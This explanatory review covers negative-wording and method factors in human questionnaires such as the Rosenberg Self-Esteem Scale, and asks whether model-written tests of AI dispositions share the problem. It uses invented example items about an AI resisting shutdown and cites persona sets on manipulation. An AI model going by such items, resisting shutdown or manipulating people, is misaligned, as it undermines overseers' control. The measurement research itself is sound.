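# Negative-Wording Factors in Human Surveys and in Model-Written Tests of AI Dispositions

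## Disposition scores, keyed statements and factors

A disposition score is a number that summarises how far a language model's answers to a set of statements express one tendency, such as willingness to accept shutdown. Researchers took the method from human psychology, where questionnaires score a trait by a person's agreement with a list of statements. Many of these questionnaires mix statements worded for the trait with statements worded against it. Factor analysis, a standard statistical check on such questionnaires, often groups the negatively worded statements separately, as if they measured a second trait. Many researchers attribute this to the wording. Language models now write many of the statements that researchers use to score other models, and an easy way for a model to reverse a statement is to add "not". Nobody has settled whether statements reversed this way also form a separate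 group.

The score is based on answers, which may not match conduct. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, models agreed that one should think before acting but then often recommended impulsive actions. The narrower problem discussed below is whether the answers measure even the stated tendency, or partly reflect how the statements are worded.

### Keying, recoding and the total

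Take four statements about accepting shutdown, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers below are invented.

| Statement | Key | Cooperative model | Recoded | Model that always agrees | Recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would let my developers switch me off. | forward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. I want my operators to be able to stop me at any moment. | forward | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
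| 3. I would not let my developers switch me off. | reverse | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4. I do not want my operators to be able to stop me at any moment. | reverse | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Agreement counts towards the trait on statements 1 and 2, which are forward-keyed, and against it on statements 3 and 4, which are reverse-keyed. The researcher first recodes the answers to the reverse-keyed statements, flipping them so that a high value always means more of the trait. On a five-point scale, the recoded value is 6 minus the answer. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to a 50-item personality questionnaire in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. The score is then the mean or sum of all the answers after recoding. With Yes/No answers, the score is the percentage of statements on which the model gives the answer that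 shows the trait.

Forgetting to flip the answers to reverse-keyed items can distort a score. The cooperative model in the table averages 4.5 with the flip but 3.0 without it, which looks like indifference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, compared language models with 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item workplace survey containing 13 reverse-keyed items. They had to revise the scoring of their earlier audit because it had compared the models' unreversed answers to those 13 items with human answers that were already reversed. The correction changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion, that model samples cannot simply replace human ones.

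Keying and negation are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because they often coincide. "I would not resist a shutdown" is forward-keyed but contains a negation, while "I would resist a shutdown" is reverse-keyed and contains none. Questionnaire writers can reverse a statement in several ways, of which adding "not" is the most mechanical.

### What a balanced scale cancels

If a model answers "Yes" to everything, its score equals the share of forward-keyed items in the test, meaning items on which "Yes" shows the trait. It scores 100% if every item is forward-keyed, 50% on a balanced scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and 0% if every item is reverse-keyed.

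Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, whichever way the item was keyed. Four of these were small, with one to eight billion parameters, but the fifth had 30 billion.

Most models are less extreme, and the equation that Meyer and colleagues use covers the cases in between:

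x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is a respondent's answer to an item, m is the midpoint of the scale, and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Response bias, b, is the respondent's tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and ε is noise. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while bias pushes them all the same way.

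Without noise, a model with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 on the five-point scale answers 4.5 to forward-keyed items and 2.5 to reverse-keyed ones. Recoding turns the 2.5 into 3.5, and the average of 4.5 and 3.5 is 4, the true level of the trait. With forward-keyed items only, the score would be 4.5.

Even on a balanced test, a score of 50% could come from a model that always says "Yes", from one that answers at random, or from one that accepts shutdown in some circumstances and refuses it in others. The researcher has to score the two halves of the test separately to tell these apart. The model that always says "Yes" scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a strict form of this check, the balanced key, which goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach in 1946. The tester asks about the same content in both directions and checks whether the answer changes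 with the direction or stays the same word.

The cancellation also assumes that b is the same on both halves of the scale. If the word "not" itself moves the model another half point towards agreement, the answers to the negated items rise from 2.5 to 3.0, which recodes to 3.0, and the score becomes 3.75. A balanced scale removes a general tendency to agree, but not an effect found only in the negated half.

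### From correlations to factors

Researchers who use a total score assume that the statements measure one thing. The usual way to check this is factor analysis. Researchers first compute the correlation between every pair of items across respondents, which shows whether respondents who score high on one item also tend to score high on the other. When scores on several items rise and fall together, researchers explain the pattern by an unseen variable, called a factor, that influences all of them.

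Suppose a few hundred respondents answer the four shutdown statements and, after recoding, every pair of statements correlates at 0.5. A single factor can explain all of these correlations. A statement's loading is the strength and sign of its relation to a factor. With one factor and standardised answers, the loading is the correlation between the statement and the factor. In this model, the correlation between two statements is the product of their loadings, so a loading of about 0.71 for each statement gives 0.5 for every pair.

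Now change the invented numbers. Statements 1 and 2 correlate at 0.7, and so do statements 3 and 4, but any statement from one pair correlates with any from the other at only 0.3:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

No single factor can produce this table. One solution has a trait factor, on which all four items load at 0.71, and a second factor, on which statements 1 and 2 load at +0.45 and statements 3 and 4 at −0.45. Multiplying the loadings gives correlations of 0.5 + 0.2 within a pair and 0.5 − 0.2 between pairs, which match the table. If the second factor comes from how the items read, it is a wording factor, one kind of method factor (a factor produced by how people or models word or answer items, and not by the trait). The correlations alone cannot establish this,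 because statements 3 and 4 are both negated and reverse-keyed, and they might also measure a real second attitude, such as resistance to control as distinct from a lack of enthusiasm for it.

Recoding only changes the signs of some loadings, so it can neither create nor remove such a factor. Without recoding, reverse-keyed items should load on the trait factor with the opposite sign to forward-keyed items. Sühr and colleagues used this expectation to test whether models answer as people do.

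Eigenvalues are the first guide to how many factors a table needs. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in all the items one factor accounts for, with one item's variation as the unit, so the eigenvalues of a four-item table add up to 4. The uniform table has eigenvalues of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the split table has 2.3, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.3. An old rule of thumb keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which would just admit the split table's second factor, but this rule tends to keep too many factors. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, instead compares each eigenvalue with what random data of the same size would yield.

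The number of factors in real data can be very clear. In *Psychometric validation of the WHO-5 and WHO-4 well-being index scales*, a study of Japanese schoolchildren, the five WHO-5 items gave eigenvalues of 3.763, 0.486, 0.333, 0.274 and 0.143. One factor accounts for three quarters of the variation, and the items' loadings on it range from 0.70 to 0.95.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. Exploratory factor analysis estimates a loading for every item on every factor, and the researcher then looks at which items group together. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about which items belong to which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero, and tests how well the resulting model reproduces the data. It suits hypotheses that are already specific, such as the hypothesis that the negated items share a factor of their own.

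Two fit indices recur in this literature. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the hypothesised model fits than a more restricted one, usually one in which the items are uncorrelated. Values near 1 indicate good fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the covariances implied by the model are from the observed ones, so lower values are better. Covariances are correlations before standardising. By convention, a model fits well if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06.

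Those thresholds deserve less trust than they get. They come from Hu and Bentler's simulations of models with three factors and five items per factor, and *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) points out that the results may not apply to, say, a one-factor model. The indices also react to sample size, the strength of the loadings and the number of answer options, none of which determines whether the model is right. In the Japanese study, for example, the five-item scale has a nearly perfect CFI of 0.997 but an RMSEA of 0.076, which fails. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* takes a more careful approach for answers on short rating scales, simulating data for which the model is correct and setting each threshold so that it would reject that model one time in twenty. The resulting thresholds often differed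 from the customary ones. Disposition tests with Yes/No answers have the fewest options possible, so a verdict that depends on the difference between 0.94 and 0.95 is not persuasive.

### Factors come from differences

Correlations depend only on how respondents differ from one another. If every respondent agrees half a point more with a statement because it contains "not", the statement's mean rises by half a point. Each respondent stays the same distance from the mean, so the correlations do not change unless some answers hit the end of the scale. The shift therefore distorts every score but does not create a factor.

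Suppose instead that the word raises some respondents' agreement by a full point and doesn't affect others. The respondents it affects will agree unusually often with all the negated items. Responses to those items will then correlate for a reason unrelated to the trait, and a factor analysis will pick up that correlation.

Scores can be badly biased even when a factor analysis finds no wording factor, and a large average effect of negation is not evidence of such a factor. Researchers can measure the average effect in a single model, but they need many respondents who differ from one another to identify a factor.

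When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire without further instructions, the answers to most items did not vary, even when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Factor analysis depends on correlations between items, so they could not run it on these answers. They got variation by having each model play 100 fictional characters in turn. Meyer and colleagues instead treated each of their 56 models as one respondent. Factors found across models describe how the models differ, whereas those found across characters describe how one model changes its answers from character to character.

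### Statements written by language models

The best-known model-written items are the persona sets in the Model-Written Evaluations, which Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2022. The collection covers politics, ethics, personality and behaviours that could be dangerous in an AI system. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, count 135 behavioural categories with 1,000 statements each. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, report that a language model generated the statements and that the answers in the persona sets are always Yes or No.

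Each entry has a prompt, the answer that matches the behaviour and the answer that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reproduces one from a set on willingness to manipulate people in pursuit of a goal. The prompt asks whether the model would say a statement that begins "I will clearly communicate my true motives and intentions", even if that hindered its goals. The matching answer is "No", so the item is reverse-keyed even though it does not contain the word "not". The entry has no field for how the writer reversed the item.

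Each persona's set is balanced, with 500 statements that the persona agrees with and 500 that it disagrees with (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*). A model that always says "Yes" therefore scores 50% on the full set. Oesterheld and colleagues drew 100 statements from each of 22 personas, but models often refused to answer, and only 197 statements received a valid response from every model and method. The lost statements may not have been split equally between the two keys.

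Researchers still use the persona sets, and not only for scoring. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used 26 of them to build steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to a model's internal activations to strengthen a behaviour. The researcher finds the direction by comparing activations on matching and non-matching answers, so it can also reflect any other difference between those answers. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer words but still found that steering often worked better when a particular word, more often "Yes", was the matching answer. They did not examine whether the statements contained negations.

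Suppose a language model writes statements in favour of accepting shutdown and negates them to make the reverse-keyed items, and a varied group of models answers both sets. Part of the structure in their scores would reflect the negation if, after accounting for the disposition, the negated items still correlated with one another but not with reverse-keyed items that contain no negation. No published study appears to have tested this on model-written items. The closest evidence comes from human questionnaires, which have used statements containing "not" for decades.

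## The separate factor of negatively worded items in human questionnaires

Researchers have worded questionnaire statements in two directions for almost as long as they have used rating scales. In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert suggested wording half of a scale's statements toward the opposite pole of the attitude, to expose people who agree with everything. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a review of the debate that followed, reports that scales that mix the two directions are commonly less consistent and often show more than one factor.

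Researchers in this field usually call reverse-keyed items "negatively worded", whether or not they contain a negation. The term covers both "I certainly feel useless at times" and "I feel I do not have much to be proud of". A negative-wording factor is therefore a factor of reverse-keyed items, only some of which are negated.

### The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale

Both statements come from Morris Rosenberg's 1965 ten-item scale, which has become the main test case. Rosenberg wanted to measure one thing, a person's overall attitude towards themselves. Five statements are favourable, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself", and five are unfavourable. People answer on a four-point scale.

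Exploratory factor analyses soon found two factors, one for each half. Some researchers took them for two parts of self-esteem and gave them names such as self-confidence and self-deprecation (García-Batista, Guerra-Peña and colleagues, 2021, *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*). The distinction is plausible, since a person can believe they have good qualities and still often feel useless.

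Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller rejected this reading in 1979. They argued that two real traits should relate differently to other variables. They correlated both factors with 16 outside criteria, and the two correlations did not differ significantly for any of them (Tomas and Oliver, 1999, *Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale*). They concluded that the scale measures one dimension of self-esteem, contaminated by response bias. Kaufman and colleagues offered another reading in 1991, based on a version of the scale with only three negatively worded statements. They separated general evaluations of oneself from passing ones, such as feeling useless "at times".

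### One trait, two traits, or a trait and its wording

Under all of these readings, most of the negative items should group together, so an exploratory analysis cannot distinguish between them. With confirmatory analysis, researchers can at least compare how well the readings fit as rival models. Marsh (1996), in *Positive and Negative Global Self-Esteem*, did this with seven Rosenberg items, four positive and three negative, from a large American survey of school pupils. The best of his six models had a single self-esteem factor and allowed correlations beyond what that factor explained, both among the negative items and between two of the positive ones. Marsh calls factors that come from wording "artifactors". However, Kaufman's model also fitted these data well, with a CFI of 0.979.

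Later researchers disagreed about which half of the scale shows the effect. DiStefano and Motl (2006), like Marsh, found that it was stronger among the negative items. In *Question Wording Effects in the Assessment of Global Self-Esteem*, Dunbar, Ford and colleagues (2000) tried to replicate Marsh's analysis in two samples of adults who answered all ten items, but favoured an effect among the positive items. In *Longitudinal Tests of Competing Factor Structures for the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, Marsh, Scalas and Nagengast (2010) pointed out that many of these studies compared only a few of the possible models.

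Two studies compared nearly the full set. Tomás and Oliver gave a Spanish translation of the ten items to 640 high school students in Valencia, with a mean age of 15.8. Marsh and colleagues used answers from American boys surveyed four times between early tenth grade and a year after high school, during which the sample shrank from 2,213 to 1,620. The boys rated how often each statement was true, in a version with six positive and four negative items. The table gives the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), which is similar to the CFI and penalises a model for extra parameters.

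| Model | Valencia students | American boys, range over four waves |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.779 | 0.700–0.753 |
| Two correlated traits | 0.856 | 0.936–0.961 |
| One trait and a factor for negative items | 0.948 | 0.932–0.957 |
| One trait and a factor for positive items | 0.841 | 0.970–0.976 |
| One trait and a factor for each direction | 0.968 | 0.956–0.970 |

A model with a single trait fits badly in both groups, but the other results differ. In Valencia, the factor for negative items accounts for most of the improvement in fit, and a model with a factor for only the positive items fits no better than one with two traits. Among the American boys, a model with a factor for only the positive items gives an adequate fit, and one with two traits fits almost as well. The different versions of the scale may explain part of this. The models are also ambiguous, because when only one half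 of the scale has its own factor, the other half in effect defines the self-esteem trait.

Marsh and colleagues preferred the last model, with a factor for each direction, mainly because it fitted best when they analysed all four waves together. Even in this model, self-esteem explains the positive items much better than the negative ones. Squaring the loadings from the first wave shows that the self-esteem factor explains about 32% of the variation in an average positive item but only 6% in an average negative one. The negative factor, which is supposed to be a nuisance, explains 26% of the variation in the negative items, about four times as much as self-esteem does.

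In the Valencia data, two of the five negative items had loadings of 0.66 and 0.68 in absolute value on the negative factor in the model with both wording factors. Kaufman and colleagues had called these two items transient. The other three, including the one about not having much to be proud of, had loadings of 0.27 or less. This factor could reflect passing moods, or just the similarity between two sentences, but it is hard to see it as a general effect of negative wording.

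Studies that pool many samples give more stable results. *Factor Structures of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (2012), a meta-analysis of 80 samples with 32,491 people, generally supported two factors but recommended treating the scale as having one factor until someone shows that the two factors measure different things. In a later analysis of 113 samples with 140,671 people, the best model had a general self-esteem factor and a factor for each direction of wording, but the two wording factors accounted for less than 15% of the variation that the model explained.

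### What "spurious" can mean

Researchers who call the second factor spurious do not all mean the same thing. The factor is clearly not spurious in the sense of being an accident of sampling, since it has turned up in many countries and languages for half a century.

The factor could also be a passing disturbance that arises anew each time people fill in the questionnaire. Marsh and colleagues call this an ephemeral artifact. Researchers can test for it by giving the same people the questionnaire again.

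A third possibility is that people differ on the factor, but only in how they answer. For example, some people might always hesitate to reject a harsh statement, whatever it is about. Their habit would produce a stable factor that may be related to their personality but would not measure a second kind of self-esteem. From here on, a factor is called spurious if it comes from the wording or from habits of answering rather than from a second trait, since this is the sense that matters for a test score.

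Such a factor can also appear without a second trait or any bad answering habits. Suppose a researcher measures height with the statements "I am tall" and "I am short". Tall people agree with the first and reject the second, short people do the opposite, and people of average height reject both. All of them have answered correctly, and height is one dimension. But the usual factor model is linear, so it assumes that agreement with "I am short" falls as steadily as agreement with "I am tall" rises. People of average height don't fit this pattern, so the model needs a second factor to account for their answers. Kam and colleagues asked people about their height in this way in 2021 and argued that average respondents were the main source of the extra factor. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* concludes more generally that answers can be inconsistent with a model without being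 illogical. Someone with middling self-esteem can likewise deny both being satisfied with themselves and being useless.

### The argument that the factor is spurious

The argument that the negative-wording factor is not a second trait rests on three claims. The factor follows item wording across unrelated scales, it shrinks when the items are reworded, and it adds no information about the trait being measured. Each claim has some support but also a weak point.

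Similar splits occur on other questionnaires. Motl, Conroy and Horan, in *The Social Physique Anxiety Scale*, describe the same dispute over a measure of how anxious people are about others judging their bodies. In Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026), *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, 1,796 American university students rated their physical appearance on a balanced ten-item scale. A one-trait model had a CFI of 0.829, and adding a factor for each wording direction raised it to 0.966. Wording accounted for 8.5% to 8.8% of the variation in total scores. It is unlikely that self-esteem, body anxiety and views of one's own looks each consist of two traits that divide exactly where the wording does.

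The coincidence is less strange if opposites are often psychologically separate. In every balanced scale, reverse-keyed statements differ from forward-keyed ones in content as well as wording. Feeling ugly, for example, might not be just the absence of feeling attractive. Content also seems to matter within the negative half. In *Analysing global dimensions of self-esteem*, 480 Australian undergraduates answered a balanced scale that covers both liking oneself and feeling competent. The negative items split into self-disliking and self-incompetence, while the positive items stayed together. An effect of wording direction alone would not divide the negative items by topic.

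A stronger test is whether items about different traits correlate because they are keyed in the same direction. Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives (2020) found something like this in an aggression questionnaire. The forward-keyed items on indirect aggression correlated at 0.39 with the forward-keyed items on physical aggression, but only at 0.155 with the reverse-keyed items on indirect aggression, so direction mattered more than topic. The two kinds of aggression are related, which probably accounts for some of the 0.39. The low correlation between the two halves of the indirect aggression scale is harder to explain, unless the reverse-keyed half measures something else, such as self-control.

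The same study provides the best evidence on the effect of changing the wording. Vigil-Colet and colleagues randomly gave 619 university students one of two versions of the questionnaire. The standard version had 12 forward-keyed and 11 reverse-keyed items. In the other version, all 11 reverse-keyed items were rewritten as forward-keyed, so that "Even though I am angry, my way of speaking is not very aggressive" became "When I am angry, my way of speaking is very aggressive". The questionnaire should yield three factors, for physical, verbal and indirect aggression, and the rewritten version did, apart from two stray items. In the standard version, one factor combined forward-keyed items on physical and indirect aggression, and another combined the reverse-keyed items from the same two scales. When the researchers statistically removed acquiescence, the standard version also showed roughly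 the expected factors.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the rewriting must have caused the difference. But it also changed the meaning of the items. The original sentence asks about restraint in anger and the new one about aggression in anger. If restraint were a separate trait, the rewriting would have removed it from the questionnaire along with the reversed wording. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* makes the same point about dropping reverse-keyed items altogether: this hides any second dimension without settling whether it exists. The statistical correction is better evidence on this point because it leaves the items unchanged, but it assumes that whatever pushes both halves of a scale in the same direction is acquiescence. Experiments that keep the meaning fixed and vary only the kind of reversal, as researchers have attempted with the Need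 for Cognition scale, come closer to isolating the effect of wording.

The factor also shrinks when researchers remove people who answer inconsistently. García-Batista and colleagues gave the Rosenberg scale to 632 people in the Dominican Republic and used two statistical methods to find those whose answers to the positively and negatively worded items conflicted. Each method flagged about 8% of the sample. Removing the people flagged by one method eliminated most of the wording effect, while removing those flagged by the other eliminated only part of it. If a few people who answer carelessly or misread the statements produce most of the factor, it can hardly be a trait that everyone has to some degree. But the result is partly circular, because the methods flag the same people whose answers create the factor. Someone who really has both high self-confidence and high self-deprecation would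 also look inconsistent.

The claim that the factor adds nothing about the trait goes back to Carmines and Zeller, who compared the positive and negative factors on 16 criteria and found no significant differences. However, a study can miss small differences, and others have reported that the two factors predict different things. In *Dimensionality of Rosenberg's self-esteem scale among normal-technical stream students in Singapore*, a study of 153 seventh-grade pupils, the positive factor predicted confidence in schoolwork and a wish to master it, while the negative factor predicted disruptive behaviour. The sample is small, and confirming that the factors predict different things would require comparing them directly on each outcome, as Carmines and Zeller did.

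Different correlations would not settle the matter either. Tomás and Oliver warn that if the outcome measure also has positively or negatively worded items, its relation to the Rosenberg scale may be biased. Someone who tends to agree with favourable statements will score high on both the positive half of the Rosenberg scale and a life-satisfaction scale with items like "I am satisfied with my life". The positive half will then predict life satisfaction better than the negative half, even if self-esteem is a single trait. Outcomes not measured by questionnaire avoid this problem.

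### Stability and personality

If wording effects arose afresh at each sitting, a boy's position on a wording factor in tenth grade would not predict his position later. Marsh and colleagues tested this by setting each wording factor's correlations between waves to zero, and the CFI for all four waves fell from 0.982 to 0.947. When they estimated the correlations instead, the values ranged from 0.39 to 0.65 for the negative factor and from 0.43 to 0.60 for the positive one. Self-esteem itself was somewhat more stable, at 0.55 to 0.82. They concluded that the wording factors are lasting response styles and acknowledged that this contradicted some of their own earlier work.

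The result rules out a purely temporary effect, at least for these boys, but not a second trait, which would also be stable. When the same researchers fitted their model with two traits, the negative trait's correlations with itself across waves ranged from 0.46 to 0.70. Their case against two traits therefore depends on model fit, which differed only slightly. The CFI over four waves was 0.971 for two traits and 0.982 for one trait with two wording factors, and both pass the usual threshold. They also describe stability as a requirement for a response style, not as proof of one.

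Links with personality can be read in the same two ways. DiStefano and Motl associated the negative factor with fear of evaluation and self-consciousness in 2006, and Quilty and colleagues linked it to emotional stability and motivation to avoid bad outcomes. In *Personality correlates of method effects due to negatively worded items*, DiStefano and Motl later examined six personality measures, and their analyses suggested that the effect is stronger in people with certain traits. Perhaps self-conscious people are reluctant to reject a harsh statement about themselves, which would be a style of answering. Or perhaps they really think badly of themselves in a way that the favourable statements do not measure. Most of these personality measures are also questionnaires, so a style of answering could affect both of the scores being correlated.

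García-Batista and colleagues are sceptical about interpreting such correlations at all. Scores on a method factor can reflect careless answers, a habit of agreeing, trouble understanding a sentence or a real second trait, and the statistical model's estimates don't show which.

Reading ability is more informative, because there is no obvious reason why a second kind of self-esteem would fade as people read better. Gnambs and Schroeders, in *Cognitive Abilities Explain Wording Effects in the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, studied 12,437 German students. The better the students were at reading and reasoning, the closer the scale came to measuring a single dimension, and the less of the variation the factor for negative items accounted for. Marsh found a similar pattern in 1986 among children aged 7 to 11. Positive and negative items meant to measure the same self-concept were almost uncorrelated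 in the youngest children and correlated at about 0.6 in the oldest. These results are probably the best evidence that part of the factor is spurious. Weak reading cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Vispoel and colleagues found a clear wording effect among university students.

### Recent validations

Researchers who validate the Rosenberg scale in new populations still find two factors and disagree about what they are. *Validation of Rosenberg self-esteem scale among Norwegian adolescents* (Moksnes, Espnes and colleagues, 2024) used samples of 1,233 and 1,816 people aged 14 to 21. The researchers expected one factor to fit better, but two fitted better in both samples. The factors divided the items exactly by wording, five positive and five negative, yet Moksnes and colleagues interpreted the factors as perceived personal competence and self-value. They did not test a model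 with one trait and separate wording factors, so they could not tell whether the split comes from competence and self-value or from the direction of the statements.

Their other measures do not settle the question either. In the larger sample, one half of the scale correlated at 0.68 with life satisfaction and −0.36 with stress, while the other half correlated at 0.52 and −0.45. Two traits could produce these differences, but so could similar wording, because the life-satisfaction scale consists of favourable statements and the stress questionnaire lists unpleasant experiences.

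The number of dimensions found in the Rosenberg scale sometimes depends on the method of analysis. *Dimensionality and Norms of the Rosenberg Self-esteem Scale* reports on a representative sample of 4,988 Germans. Confirmatory factor analysis suggested two highly correlated components of global self-esteem, but item response theory, which models how likely people at each level of a trait are to choose each answer, supported a single dimension in the same data. Language may also affect the result. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, who validated a Chinese version with 481 students, note that the factor structure varies between translations. *Exploring the Dimensionality of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (2025) describes the number of dimensions as still under debate.

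The stalemate is partly due to the kind of evidence researchers collect. Hubley, Ruddell and Zhu, in *Cracks, Gaps, and Holes in Validation Practice*, reviewed 28 validation studies of the English version and found that the studies relied mostly on internal structure, or how the items relate to one another. A second trait and a lasting response style can produce the same relations among ten items, so testing another sample on the same items is unlikely to distinguish them.

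## Why people answer reversed items differently

At least four explanations can explain why reversed items form their own factor without assuming a second trait. People may overlook the reversal, agree with almost any statement, make a mistake while working out their answer, or answer correctly in a way that the usual factor model cannot represent. Because these explanations concern how people read and answer items, researchers can test them by timing responses, changing the order of the items or looking at answers to unrelated statements, as well as by comparing factor models.

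The explanations also predict different groupings of statements. Suppose a happiness questionnaire contains "I am happy", "I am not happy", "I am sad" and "I am not sad". A happy person should agree with "I am happy" and "I am not sad", which are forward-keyed, and reject the other two. Many questionnaires contain only two or three of these kinds of statement, and then several explanations predict the same grouping.

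### Carelessness

A student filling in a teacher evaluation reads a few statements, decides that the teacher is above average and marks 4 out of 5 all the way down the page, even for statements that criticise the teacher. When the researcher recodes the critical statements, those 4s become 2s. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, use "careless" in this narrow sense. The answers still reflect the student's opinion of the teacher and are not random, so a careless student with a low opinion would mark 2 throughout.

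Schmitt and Stults used simulated data to find out how many such people it takes to create a factor. They started from three real correlation matrices of 30 items each, taken from ratings of job candidates' skills, a questionnaire on central life interests, and the Rosenberg scale combined with 20 items on job satisfaction. The average correlations were 0.36, 0.13 and 0.28, respectively. For each matrix, they turned 4, 8 or 12 randomly chosen items into reverse-keyed ones, then generated the answers of 400 respondents on a seven-point scale.

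They then recoded the reversed items for all but a random 5, 10, 15 or 20% of respondents. Leaving these answers unrecoded has the same effect as respondents ignoring the direction of the items. They ran a principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and counted how many reversed items had their highest loading on the same component.

With no careless respondents, the reversed items were scattered across the components. When 5% of respondents were careless, the reversed items began to cluster, though probably not enough for a researcher to notice. At 10%, the first component typically consisted of reversed items, and at 15% and 20%, every reversed item loaded on it. The results were much the same for all three matrices, and the number of reversed items made little difference. The items' content cannot explain the clusters, because the researchers had picked the reversed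 items at random.

Some arithmetic shows why 40 careless people out of 400 are enough to produce a negative-wording factor. Suppose every pair of items correlates at 0.28. In the simulation, the items had a mean of about 5 after recoding and a standard deviation of 1.2. Carelessness flips a person's scores on the reversed items around the midpoint of 4, so the careless group averages about 3 on them instead of 5. Within this group, forward and reversed items correlate negatively, which lowers the correlation between forward and reversed items in the whole sample from 0.28 to 0.20. The two-point drop affects all the reversed items, which raises the correlations among them from 0.28 to 0.42. This drop disappears if the average answer is at the midpoint, because flipping then leaves the mean unchanged. Carelessness should therefore distort the correlations more on questionnaires where most people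 lean the same way, as they do on self-esteem.

Schmitt and Stults acknowledge that their simulation shows only what could happen if people answered this way, not that they do. They also kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which is a lax rule. Woods (2006), in *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items*, avoided that rule by using confirmatory factor analysis with a method suited to Yes/No answers. She simulated answers to 23 items that measured one trait, 10 of them reversed, and switched the careless respondents' answers to all 10. The table gives her averages over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people each.

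| Careless respondents | CFI, one factor | CFI, two factors | Correlation between the two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

When 10% of respondents are careless, a researcher using the usual 0.95 threshold would reject the one-factor model, even though it is true. At 30%, the two halves of a good scale look like two weakly related traits. The effect is smaller when fewer items are reversed. With 30% careless respondents, the one-factor model's RMSEA was 0.14 with 10 reversed items but 0.07 with three.

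The share of real people who answer carelessly is harder to estimate. IEA's *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), a brief from an organisation that runs international school studies, reports that researchers have flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite statements too similarly. The range is wide partly because the studies used different methods and samples. Every explanation in this section can also produce such answers, so a flagged respondent was not necessarily careless.

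An experiment on item order gives better evidence. If earlier items shape what people expect to read next, people should misread a reversed statement most often when it follows a run of statements worded the other way. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert (2013) gave 306 British adults two favourable and two unfavourable statements about self-esteem. For some people, unrelated statements separated the four. For others, the two directions alternated, or two statements in one direction followed a block of four in the other. After allowing for people's general tendency to agree, the variance in how much they answered both directions alike was 0.10 when the statements were scattered, 0.17 when they alternated and 0.37 when they came in blocks. A fixed habit of agreeing would not depend on item order in this way.

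That study had no direct measure of attention, so the researchers added one in a second study, in which 595 American adults answered six statements about optimism. Near the end, one item was an instruction to leave it blank and continue. The 4.2% who ticked an answer anyway were less consistent on the optimism items, but this time the effect did not depend on the order. Failing the check also explained very little of the variation in answers, because so few people failed it. Other studies have reported failure rates of 14% to 46% on similar checks, so carelessness may matter more in other samples.

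### Acquiescence

An acquiescent person agrees more often than their level of the trait would predict. Carelessness and acquiescence are easy to confuse because a careless happy person and an acquiescent person both agree with everything. But a careless unhappy person rejects everything, including "I am sad", while an acquiescent unhappy person still tends to agree.

Bentler, Jackson and Messick (1971), in *Identification of Content and Style*, divided acquiescence into two kinds. Agreement acquiescence is agreement with any statement, and Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, note that this is what researchers usually mean by the word. Acceptance acquiescence is a readiness to see any characteristic in oneself. Someone with this tendency accepts every description but rejects every statement that denies one. In their pure forms, the two kinds give these answers:

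| Statement | Agreement acquiescence | Acceptance acquiescence |
|---|---|---|
| I am happy | agree | agree |
| I am not happy | agree | disagree |
| I am sad | agree | agree |
| I am not sad | agree | disagree |

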